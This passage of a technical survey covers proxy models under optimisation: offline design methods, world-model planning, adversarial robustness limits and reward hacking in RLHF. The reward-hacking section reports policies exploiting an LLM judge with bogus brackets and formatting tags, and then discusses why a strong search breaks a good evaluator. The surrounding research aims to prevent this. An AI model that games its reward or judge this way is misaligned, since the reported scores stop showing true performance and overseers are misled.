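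| D'Kitty robot's body | 215.9 | 390.7 | 431.6 | 341.4 | 384.3 |
| Rescaled average | 1.000 | 1.237 | 1.687 | 1.589 | 1.705 |

Yu and colleagues describe RoMA as best on four of the six tasks, but they count any score within one standard deviation of the highest average as best. RoMA has the highest average on three tasks, and its lead is clear only for the Ant. On the molecule task it leads by 0.014, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.122 between runs. The fourth task they count is D'Kitty, where RoMA ranks fourth of seven methods and falls within the margin by half a point.

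RoMA's overall lead over NEMO, 1.705 to 1.687, is about 1%. A change of roughly 150 points in either method's Hopper average would erase it, and the standard error of the difference between those two averages is about 155. The table therefore doesn't show that RoMA finds better top designs than NEMO. RoMA's advantage is larger for the median of the 128 designs, with a rescaled average of 1.103 against NEMO's 0.960. That matters to a laboratory that can make only a few of the proposed designs.

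On the Hopper task, using only the gradient term in the readjustment lowered the score from 2,466.5 to 2,183.4, and using only the consistency term lowered it to 2,081.9. These tests leave out another safeguard in RoMA, which shortens its steps as the predicted score rises above the starting score. This limits how far any error can move the search.

Nobody made the proteins or the superconductors. Simulators scored the designs in the three robot tasks, and statistical models fitted to larger data sets replaced real measurements in the other three. A high score in those three therefore comes from a second model, which may have errors of its own.

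### Lowering the score away from the data

Smoothness limits how quickly a prediction changes, but a smooth prediction can still be much too high. Conservative objective models, or COMs, which Trabucco's group introduced in 2021, lower it directly. During training, a few gradient steps from past designs produce inputs that the current proxy rates highly, and the proxy then learns to rate them lower. In outline, training minimises

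squared error on the data + λ × ( average prediction at the searched inputs − average prediction at the data )

COMs resembles adversarial training, since an inner loop searches for bad inputs and an outer loop corrects the model's predictions on them. However, an image classifier can learn the correct label of an altered picture, while nobody knows the true score of a design found by search. COMs therefore lowers the predicted scores of all such designs, including those that are truly better. A proxy trained this way tends to keep the search close to the data, which is safe but can hide improvements engineers want.

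Another group got a different result when it compared the two approaches. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested both as baselines on six Design-Bench tasks, including two where the goal is to find short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein. They report rescaled scores for the best of 128 designs, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Best past design | Plain gradient ascent | RoMA | COMs |
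|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.574 | 0.896 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.665 | 0.946 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.547 | 0.628 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

RoMA beats plain gradient ascent only on the Ant, and COMs beats plain gradient ascent only on the two robots. On the Ant, RoMA scores far below COMs, although it led by a wide margin in its own paper. Plain gradient ascent also did worse on the Ant than in RoMA's paper, where it came second among seven methods. Here it scores well below the best past design, so the task or its settings probably changed between the two papers.

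The protections may be unnecessary when a search can't move far from the data. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences, so none is very different from the data. The robots have 56 or 60 continuous settings, which allow many more designs that the proxy could score wrongly.

### How much the proxy depends on its exact weights

Dao's group developed two penalties that can be added to many existing design methods. Both measure how much the proxy's average prediction changes when its weights change. One of them, BOSS, uses *surrogate sensitivity* ("surrogate" is another word for proxy), the probability that a random weight change v shifts the average prediction by at least α:

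probability that | average f(x; w + v) − average f(x; w) | ≥ α

Training adjusts the mean and spread of the random changes, within limits, to maximize this probability, while the proxy is trained to keep it low.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, use the worst case instead of a probability. *Surrogate sharpness* is

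the largest | average f(x; w + v) − average f(x; w) | over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ ≈ ρ‖∇w average f(x; w)‖₂

IGNITE keeps this quantity near or below a threshold during training. Unlike sharpness-aware minimisation, which limits changes in the loss, it limits changes in the model's prediction, because a design search tries to increase that prediction.

Their reasoning assumes that some network near the trained one equals the true objective. If so, and if all the networks in that neighbourhood give similar predictions, the trained network's predictions must be close to the true values. This is a strong assumption, because nothing guarantees that any network within their chosen weight distance, ρ = 0.05, equals the true objective.

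The definition also averages over designs before it takes the absolute value. If a weight change raises half of the predictions by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, the average stays the same and neither penalty changes, even though the model may now score a different design highest.

Dao and colleagues prove that low sharpness on past designs implies low sharpness on new ones. The theorem requires the average prediction to curve upwards whichever direction the weights move in. An ordinary regression network does not meet this condition, because its prediction is linear in the constant its last layer adds.

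In practice, the penalties often improve results, but usually only slightly. Dao's group added each penalty to 11 design methods. The figures below are in points, where 100 points equal a rescaled score of 1.

| Penalty | Cases improved | Cases made worse | Average gain where it helped | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 56 of 66 | 3 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| IGNITE | 35 of 44 | 4 | 1.9 | 9.6 |

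One case accounts for about a quarter of BOSS's total gain, and without it the average gain falls to 1.6 points. Many individual gains are also smaller than the variation between runs. For example, IGNITE raised RoMA's average Ant score from 0.569 to 0.615, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.085 for both averages. Many small gains in the same direction are therefore better evidence than any single gain. IGNITE beat sharpness-aware minimisation in seven of eight direct comparisons, which supports penalising changes in the prediction rather than changes in the loss.

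The reported results depend partly on the choice of tasks. The main IGNITE experiments omit Hopper, Superconductor and a drug-molecule task because the scoring functions for these tasks are inaccurate or noisy. Hopper and Superconductor were two of the six tasks in RoMA's original comparison.

### Planning through a world model

A plan is a design spread over time, and a *world model* plays the part of the proxy. It takes the current state z and an action a, and predicts the next state, F(z, a). When the input is a camera picture, the state is usually a long list of numbers that a separate image network computes from it. A planner chains the predictions together and looks for the actions that end closest to a goal:

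minimise ‖z_final − z_goal‖² over the actions a₁, …, a_H, where zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

A gradient planner starts with random actions, calculates how each one affects the predicted final state, and adjusts them all together. The usual alternative, the cross-entropy method (CEM), uses no gradients. It tries many action sequences in the model, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats. This takes much longer than gradient planning.

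Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured how far gradient planning goes wrong by running the plans in a simulator:

gap = true final distance to the goal − predicted final distance

They did this for 50 tasks in PointMaze, where a planner steers a ball through a maze. As gradient planning continued, the predicted distance fell but the true distance didn't, so the gap between them grew. CEM showed almost no gap with the same kind of model. The planner uses only the predicted distance, so it can't distinguish model errors from real progress.

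Agrawal and colleagues considered two possible causes and tried a remedy for each. The search may reach states that are missing from the training data, or the predicted distance may vary so unevenly with the actions that the search stops in a bad local minimum.

For missing states, they ran the gradient planner, carried out its actions in the simulator, recorded the states that really followed, and trained the model on the corrected sequences. For ruggedness, they used adversarial training on states and actions:

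minimise over w the average of [ the largest ‖F(z + r_z, a + r_a; w) − z′‖² over all allowed r_z and r_a ]

where z′ is the recorded next state, and each change stays within its own L-infinity limit. They found the changes with a single gradient-sign step of 1.25 times the limit, clipped back to it, the same ratio that Wong's group used for images. PGD worked about as well but took more computation.

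The table shows the share of tasks that the planner completed. The first three columns of results are for gradient planning, and the last is for CEM with the ordinary model.

| Task | Ordinary model | Simulator-corrected data | Adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| PushT (pushing a block into place) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall (moving past a barrier) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

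On PushT, gradient planning with the adversarially trained model was also more than ten times as fast as CEM. Every percentage in the table is even, which suggests 50 trials per setting. If so, the lead over CEM on PointMaze is only three trials, but the improvement from 68% to 98% is fifteen trials and is very unlikely to be chance.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning work. The results on PushT and Wall support this, since corrected data left the success rate unchanged on both and the ruggedness unchanged on PushT. The PointMaze results fit less well, because corrected data raised the success rate by 20 points. It did so without reducing the measured gap, so the gap does not fully explain which plans succeed. Producing corrected data also requires a simulator, and anyone with a fast, accurate one has less need for a learned model.

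In adversarial training on images, the original label stays correct, but here changing the input can change the correct answer. If a robot pushes a little harder, the block ends up somewhere else. The model is nevertheless trained to predict the original next state, with action changes that may be as large as the usual variation between actions. It therefore learns to underestimate the effect of its inputs, while the surface to be searched becomes smoother. This tradeoff seems worthwhile when the limits on action changes are moderate, but Agrawal and colleagues found that limits set too large made planning worse.

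They also tested planning on recordings of people moving, where each action has 48 numbers. Gradient planning predicted distant body poses better with the adversarially trained model than with the ordinary one. CEM, which has to sample a space that grows rapidly with the number of action values, was the worst of the three on the longest plans. None of these plans ran on a physical robot.

### Blocking the gradient that the search exploits

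Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, leave the world model as it is and change the planner. Theirs, called GRASP, chooses the intermediate states as well as the actions. It begins from a loss that penalises any step the model would not predict:

the sum over t of ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖², with the first state fixed and the last one equal to the goal

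The planner can evaluate all the steps in parallel instead of in order, which helps with long plans. But it can now also alter the states it feeds into the model, and these contain far more numbers than the actions do. Psenka and colleagues made adversarial examples for a world model by taking states far from the goal and moving each a small step along the gradient. From the altered state, the model predicted that the system would reach the goal in one step while doing nothing.

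GRASP therefore treats the state entering the model as a constant when it calculates gradients. The gradient can still change the actions, and it can pull each state towards the prediction from the step before, but it can't adjust a state to fool the next prediction. This creates a new problem, since nothing now draws the early steps towards the goal. Psenka and colleagues add a second term to do that:

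γ × the sum over t of ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − goal‖²

They also add random noise to the states, to help the search leave bad local minima such as a straight line through a wall.

Some compromise is provably unavoidable, because no differentiable loss can leave out the model's state gradients and still have its minima exactly at the plans that are feasible under the model. GRASP compensates by regularly running the full chain of predictions and adjusting the actions with ordinary gradients. Without these corrections, success on one version of PushT fell from 59.0% to 1.6%. Gradients pass through the states again during the corrections, but the planner can't alter the states freely because each one has to be the model's own prediction.

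In the same version of the task, blocking the state gradients raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. With 500 trials per setting, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. CEM succeeded slightly more often, at 61.4%, but its typical successful search took 35 seconds instead of 8.5. For plans twice as long, GRASP succeeded 10.4% of the time and CEM 2.8%.

However, Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned world model, so a plan that reaches the goal only because of an error in the model would count as a success. Their results show that blocking the gradient helps the search find plans that succeed under the model. Only a test like the one Agrawal's group ran in a simulator could show whether the plans are also more realistic.

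### Policies that exploit a reward model

In the training of language models, the same kind of failure goes by the name *reward hacking*. Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = s( R*(a) − R*(b) ), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

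and R* is the true reward. The developers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In this search, the policy writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The search produces a new set of weights, and a policy with those weights writes overrated answers. Strictly, these answers are not gradient-found inputs, because the search doesn't follow the reward model's gradient with respect to an answer, but they exploit errors in a learned model in the same way.

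Developers usually limit reward hacking with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point. This keeps the policy where the reward model has training data, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the steepness of the reward with respect to the policy's weights instead. With φ for those weights and J for the average score from the reward model, they

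maximise J(φ) − γ‖∇φ J(φ)‖₂² over φ

They estimate the penalty's effect from two gradients, one at φ and one a short distance along the first gradient. Computing the extra gradient takes little time. In one experiment, it added about 0.09 seconds to a step in which writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Their argument for why this should help has three parts. First, a gradient penalty favours flat maxima, where a small change to the policy's weights lowers the average score only slightly. Second, if small weight changes barely affect the score, small changes to the policy's answers should barely affect it either. Third, a reward model that gives very different scores to nearly identical answers must be wrong about some of them.

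The third part assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. Two answers within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Suppose that the reward model's scores for such a pair differ by more than K, which is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces these sharp pairs with probability P, then

extra loss of the reward model ≥ 2 ( s(K) − s(Lδ) )² × P

where the extra loss is the reward model's cross-entropy loss on people's choices, minus the loss that the true reward would have. For K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the reward model is at least 95% sure of a preference that people share at most 62% of the time. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.02. A policy that produces fewer sharp pairs removes this particular source of error.

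The second part needs stronger assumptions. Answers have to be points in a continuous space, and the policy has to add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to an average answer. The reward model's curvature must also stay below a limit β. The slope of the reward at the average answer is then at most

L̂/D + βD/2 + β × the average length of the noise

where L̂ is the largest fall in score under the allowed weight changes, and D is how far those changes move the average answer. A perfectly flat maximum removes only the first term. If the reward model has high curvature, the other two can remain large, so the argument works best for a reward model that is already fairly smooth.

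Several of these assumptions fail for language models. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. In arithmetic, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward jumps between two nearly identical answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method still works.

### What happened in training

In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues treated a larger reward model as the truth to measure the smaller one's errors throughout training. They kept the usual divergence penalty, rather than penalising the gradient directly, and reset its reference point to the current policy at regular intervals. Between resets, the gradient first rose and then fell, and the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error fell with it. The resets raised the win rate of a policy with one billion weights from 62.2%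 to 78.1%, though the strongest of the four policies they tested gained nothing. Flatness and accuracy went together in these measurements, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

The explicit penalty gave its clearest results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A policy learned from either a program that compared its answer with the correct one or a small language model acting as judge. The judge could see the correct answer but could still be fooled. The table gives the share of test problems that the policy really solved.

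| Training | 0.5 billion weights, program | 1.5 billion weights, program | 0.5 billion weights, judge | 1.5 billion weights, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Divergence penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Training against the judge without a penalty took the larger policy from 37.5% down to 1.9%. With the smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues saw answers full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. The gradient's length rose as this reward hacking began.

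The gradient penalty also helped when the program checked the answers. The program gave separate points for the right format, but it didn't misjudge correctness, so part of the benefit may have nothing to do with errors in a learned reward. For the smaller policy, the penalty added 4 points with the program and 20 with the judge, so general improvements to training probably explain only a small part of the larger gain.

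On a test of general instructions, the penalty raised the win rate of a policy with three billion weights to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the divergence penalty. It helped most when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodic resets did slightly better than the penalty.

The method can't protect a policy from a region where the reward model's scores are flat and wrong. Suppose the reward model gives full marks to every long, confident answer. Small changes to such an answer leave its score unchanged, so the gradient is close to zero and the penalty does nothing to move the policy away. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even cause reward hacking in this case, and that a small gradient would then falsely reassure developers. They didn't observe this in their experiments, but the policies were small, and a longer or stronger search would have had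 more chances to find such a region.

### A good judge under a strong search

Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, makes a more general argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A function that classifies actions as good or bad may almost always be right on ordinary inputs but still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, because the search produces very unusual inputs.

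Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a judge used in a search. Suppose one plan in a billion is excellent, and the judge rates one bad plan in a million as excellent. It is right about 99.9999% of random plans, but the plans it rates as excellent include about a thousand bad ones for every excellent one. Someone who checks a thousand random plans will probably never see an error, but almost all the plans returned by a search through a trillion will be bad. A gradient search can find these errors after trying far fewer plans because it moves directly towards high ratings.

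A model can be very strong at a task and still have this problem. KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human, but it still loses to opponents that researchers trained specifically to exploit it. It plays badly in positions that had rarely come up in its training games.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means searching for plans that the model overrates, correcting their ratings, and training again. This works for photographs because the perturbation ball limits what the attacker may change and guarantees that the original label still applies. A search over plans has no such ball, so someone would have to rate the new plans. That is slow, and people also make mistakes about unfamiliar cases. Image changes computed to fool networks even bias people's judgements slightly.

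A more optimistic reply is that adversarial examples often use patterns that do predict the label, as the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested. If so, the network has learned what its training rewarded, and better training should be able to fix the problem. This helps explain the cause, but the scoring model is still not safe to search against in the meantime, since a search can exploit a useful but fragile pattern as easily as a meaningless one.

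Developers can also avoid the extreme search by sampling typical outputs instead of maximising a score. Image generators work this way, and they produce convincing faces without a list of everything a face needs. A system that proposed typical good plans might be safe for the same reason. The difficulty returns when someone asks for results much better than typical. Suppose random button presses pass the first level of a video game less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model trained on a million random games would have no examples of the second level in its training data. It would have to extrapolate to produce a game with a very high score, so sampling would have the same weakness as search.

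Smoothing partly helps, because it can let a search run longer before going wrong. When Dao's group added BOSS to plain gradient ascent and to COMs, the designs were worse at first but better after many steps. But all the experiments above used modest searches, with a few hundred gradient steps for a design or at most about a thousand training steps for the small policies. They don't show how a smoothed model would perform under a search thousands of times as strong.

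Overrated designs and plans do less harm when they are checked against reality before their errors have serious consequences. A laboratory that makes and measures 128 proposed proteins will waste some work on the overrated ones but then discard them. The planners that Agrawal and colleagues tested carry out only the first few actions, observe the real state and plan again, which corrects many errors before they build up. The problem is most serious when someone has to carry out a whole plan with irreversible effects, based only on the model's rating.

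## What smoothness costs and where it stops

Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than networks trained without attacks. They also need more data and larger networks, and they resist mainly the kind of change used in training. Researchers disagree about whether the lost accuracy is unavoidable or comes from the limits of current training methods.

### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

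*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. As in the earlier analysis of SAM, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the weak features' average matches y more than 99% of the time.

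An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can move the average of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. With 3,072 weak features, the change to each is about 0.11, far less than the noise.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of unaltered inputs. The strong feature contradicts the label on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong. On the other four fifths it must side with the weak features. Now attack the inputs whose strong feature is correct. Their weak features point the wrong way, so they look exactly like the naturally conflicting inputs of the other class. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and this time it is wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p,

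robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × error rate on unaltered inputs

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data can't remove the conflict, because it lies in the task itself.

In this task, the attack moves each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages, so even an ideal observer who didn't know about the attack would usually pick the wrong label. A person looking at an attacked photograph of a dog, by contrast, normally still sees a dog.

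### Whether image classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict doesn't arise for standard image collections. They measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each collection, leaving out three duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN.

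| Images | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r by giving each input the label of the class with the nearest member. The changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. The classifier's scores are also smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

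This argument has a gap, because the distances were measured only between collected images. Two images of random noise nearly always differ by almost the full brightness range in at least one colour value. A set of 50,000 noise images labelled by coin toss would therefore pass the same test, though nobody could predict the labels of new ones. The perfect classifier also needs the distance to every possible image of a class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier.

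Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images, and they blame current training methods for the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. Under PGD, accuracy was 50 points lower on the test images than on the training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the PGD accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy, but it didn't raise PGD accuracy for plain adversarial training.

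### A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where one training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on θ and −θ. Each of the d numbers in θ is typically about 1 in size, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4).

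A linear classifier can use a single example as its weights. Its score on a new input is typically about d, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. An attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that nothing cancels. Changing every number by ε lowers the score by about

ε × d × d^(1/4)

which exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/d^(1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier needs n to be about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.

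The number of examples needed depends on the data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small changes by rounding, and one example is enough again. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robust training works much better on them than on CIFAR-10.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Each input is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1 except the last. An arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to each combination of the ±1 numbers. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can read the last number and be right every time, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier has to learn the table, and it can learn the entries only by seeing them. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of the ±1 numbers, which gives about 4.2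 million combinations. Training covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest.

Real images have more structure than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in them. CIFAR-10 images vary very little along some directions, yet a network given only those directions can still classify them well. A robust network can't use such small variations, so it has to learn a harder task from the same images.

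Some of the extra data can be unlabelled, as with TRADES. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, find that robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning if there are enough unlabelled examples. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

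### The measured loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel made this comparison in July 2026 for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench categories. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The "same design" column uses only models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

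| Category | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the same design | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and far more training data. Comparing models of the same design is fairer but still imperfect. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on extra data, which tends to make the loss look smaller. Some of the ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, and one robust model beats its baseline by 0.39 points.

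These averages also include many old defences. On CIFAR-10, a robust WideResNet-28-10 trained with 10 million generated images has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about one point below the leaderboard's figure for an ordinary network of the same design, or 2.3 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses. Developers can combine an ordinary network with a robust one. RobustBench lists one such system with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, though it must run both networks.

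The loss grows with the size of the ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a single-step training method on the same WideResNet-28-10 design, with AutoAttack at each network's own budget:

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 71.12% | 32.13% |

### The law of robustness

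A network may also need many more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for n training examples with d inputs each, a network with p weights that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels allows must have

Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes only about n weights, but fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about n × d, where d is the input dimension. The full formula also includes the noise level, the closeness of the fit and logarithmic factors.

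The proof uses the fact that a smooth function is nearly constant on typical high-dimensional data, so it can't often output both +1 and −1. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. If L is much smaller than √(nd/p), it is very unlikely that any of these functions fits all the labels.

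The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise. Without noise, a small smooth network might fit the data perfectly.
- The weights are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that every smooth function of them stays close to its average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, and so do mixtures of such distributions.

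CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so

n × d = 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million

Networks on the leaderboard range from well below this number of weights to well above it. With 6 million weights, √(nd/p) is about 5, and with 316 million it is about 0.7. But d should probably be the number of independent ways images actually vary. If d is about 20, in line with Salvatore and colleagues' estimate for natural images of one class, the law requires only a million weights. Even small CIFAR-10 networks have more, so the law alone can't explain their vulnerability.

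The same uncertainty affects Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet. They suggest that a robust ImageNet network may need 10 to 100 billion weights, at least ten times as many as robust networks had in 2021. This assumes an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of colour values. They also cite an estimate that puts the effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to roughly 600 million weights. They call this part of their argument highly speculative.

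The law bounds the network's steepest slope anywhere, but robust accuracy depends on the slopes near test images. The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, for example because training was stopped early. Having enough weights makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not produce one.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version that doesn't need isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers training examples that depend on one another and networks with several outputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

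### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness improves with larger networks and more images. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES and ten-step attacks. Their main formula for the test loss is

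loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula accurately predicted losses for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it.

With good images, it is most efficient to increase network size (N) and training set size (D) at about the same rate. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy using the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%.

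Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million different synthetic images, reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench still ranks it first, because MeanSparse's apparent lead disappeared under an adapted attack.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. Such a long extrapolation can't be precise, and it assumes that the kind of network and training stays the same. A better method could change both the speed of progress and the 90% limit.

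### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors were not the network's fault. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, a general AI model, classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

People's average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. If they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling in the scaling law, but that may be a coincidence, because the attacks targeted one network and AutoAttack would produce different images against a better one.

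The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer, because the image now seemed to show another class. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

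The exact number is uncertain because there were only a few raters, all from the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. But an image that now shows a different animal is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and a network shouldn't be expected to give it the original label.

These images also weaken the argument from class separation. No CIFAR-10 test image lies within 8/255 of a training image from another class, but some lie within 8/255 of an image that people would assign to another class. So a classifier that agrees with people probably cannot reach perfect robust accuracy on the original labels at this budget. The invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, so they account for only part of the gap between 73.71% and 100%.

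### Changes outside the ball

Training against attacks in one norm gives limited protection against attacks in another. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change four colour values by 0.25 each, or about 64/255, which is eight times the limit in standard L-infinity training. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten robust CIFAR-10 models.

Changes to real objects can be much larger still. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image and changes each colour value under it by half the brightness range has an L2 length of about 6.2, which is twelve times the usual L2 budget, and its largest change is sixteen times the usual L-infinity budget. A network might still handle a sticker or a small rotation, but training on small perturbations doesn't directly teach it to.

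In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models on a broader set of changes, including random noise, geometric masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples made it more robust to changes in structure but not in colour. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2%, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections.

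### Robust networks and human perception

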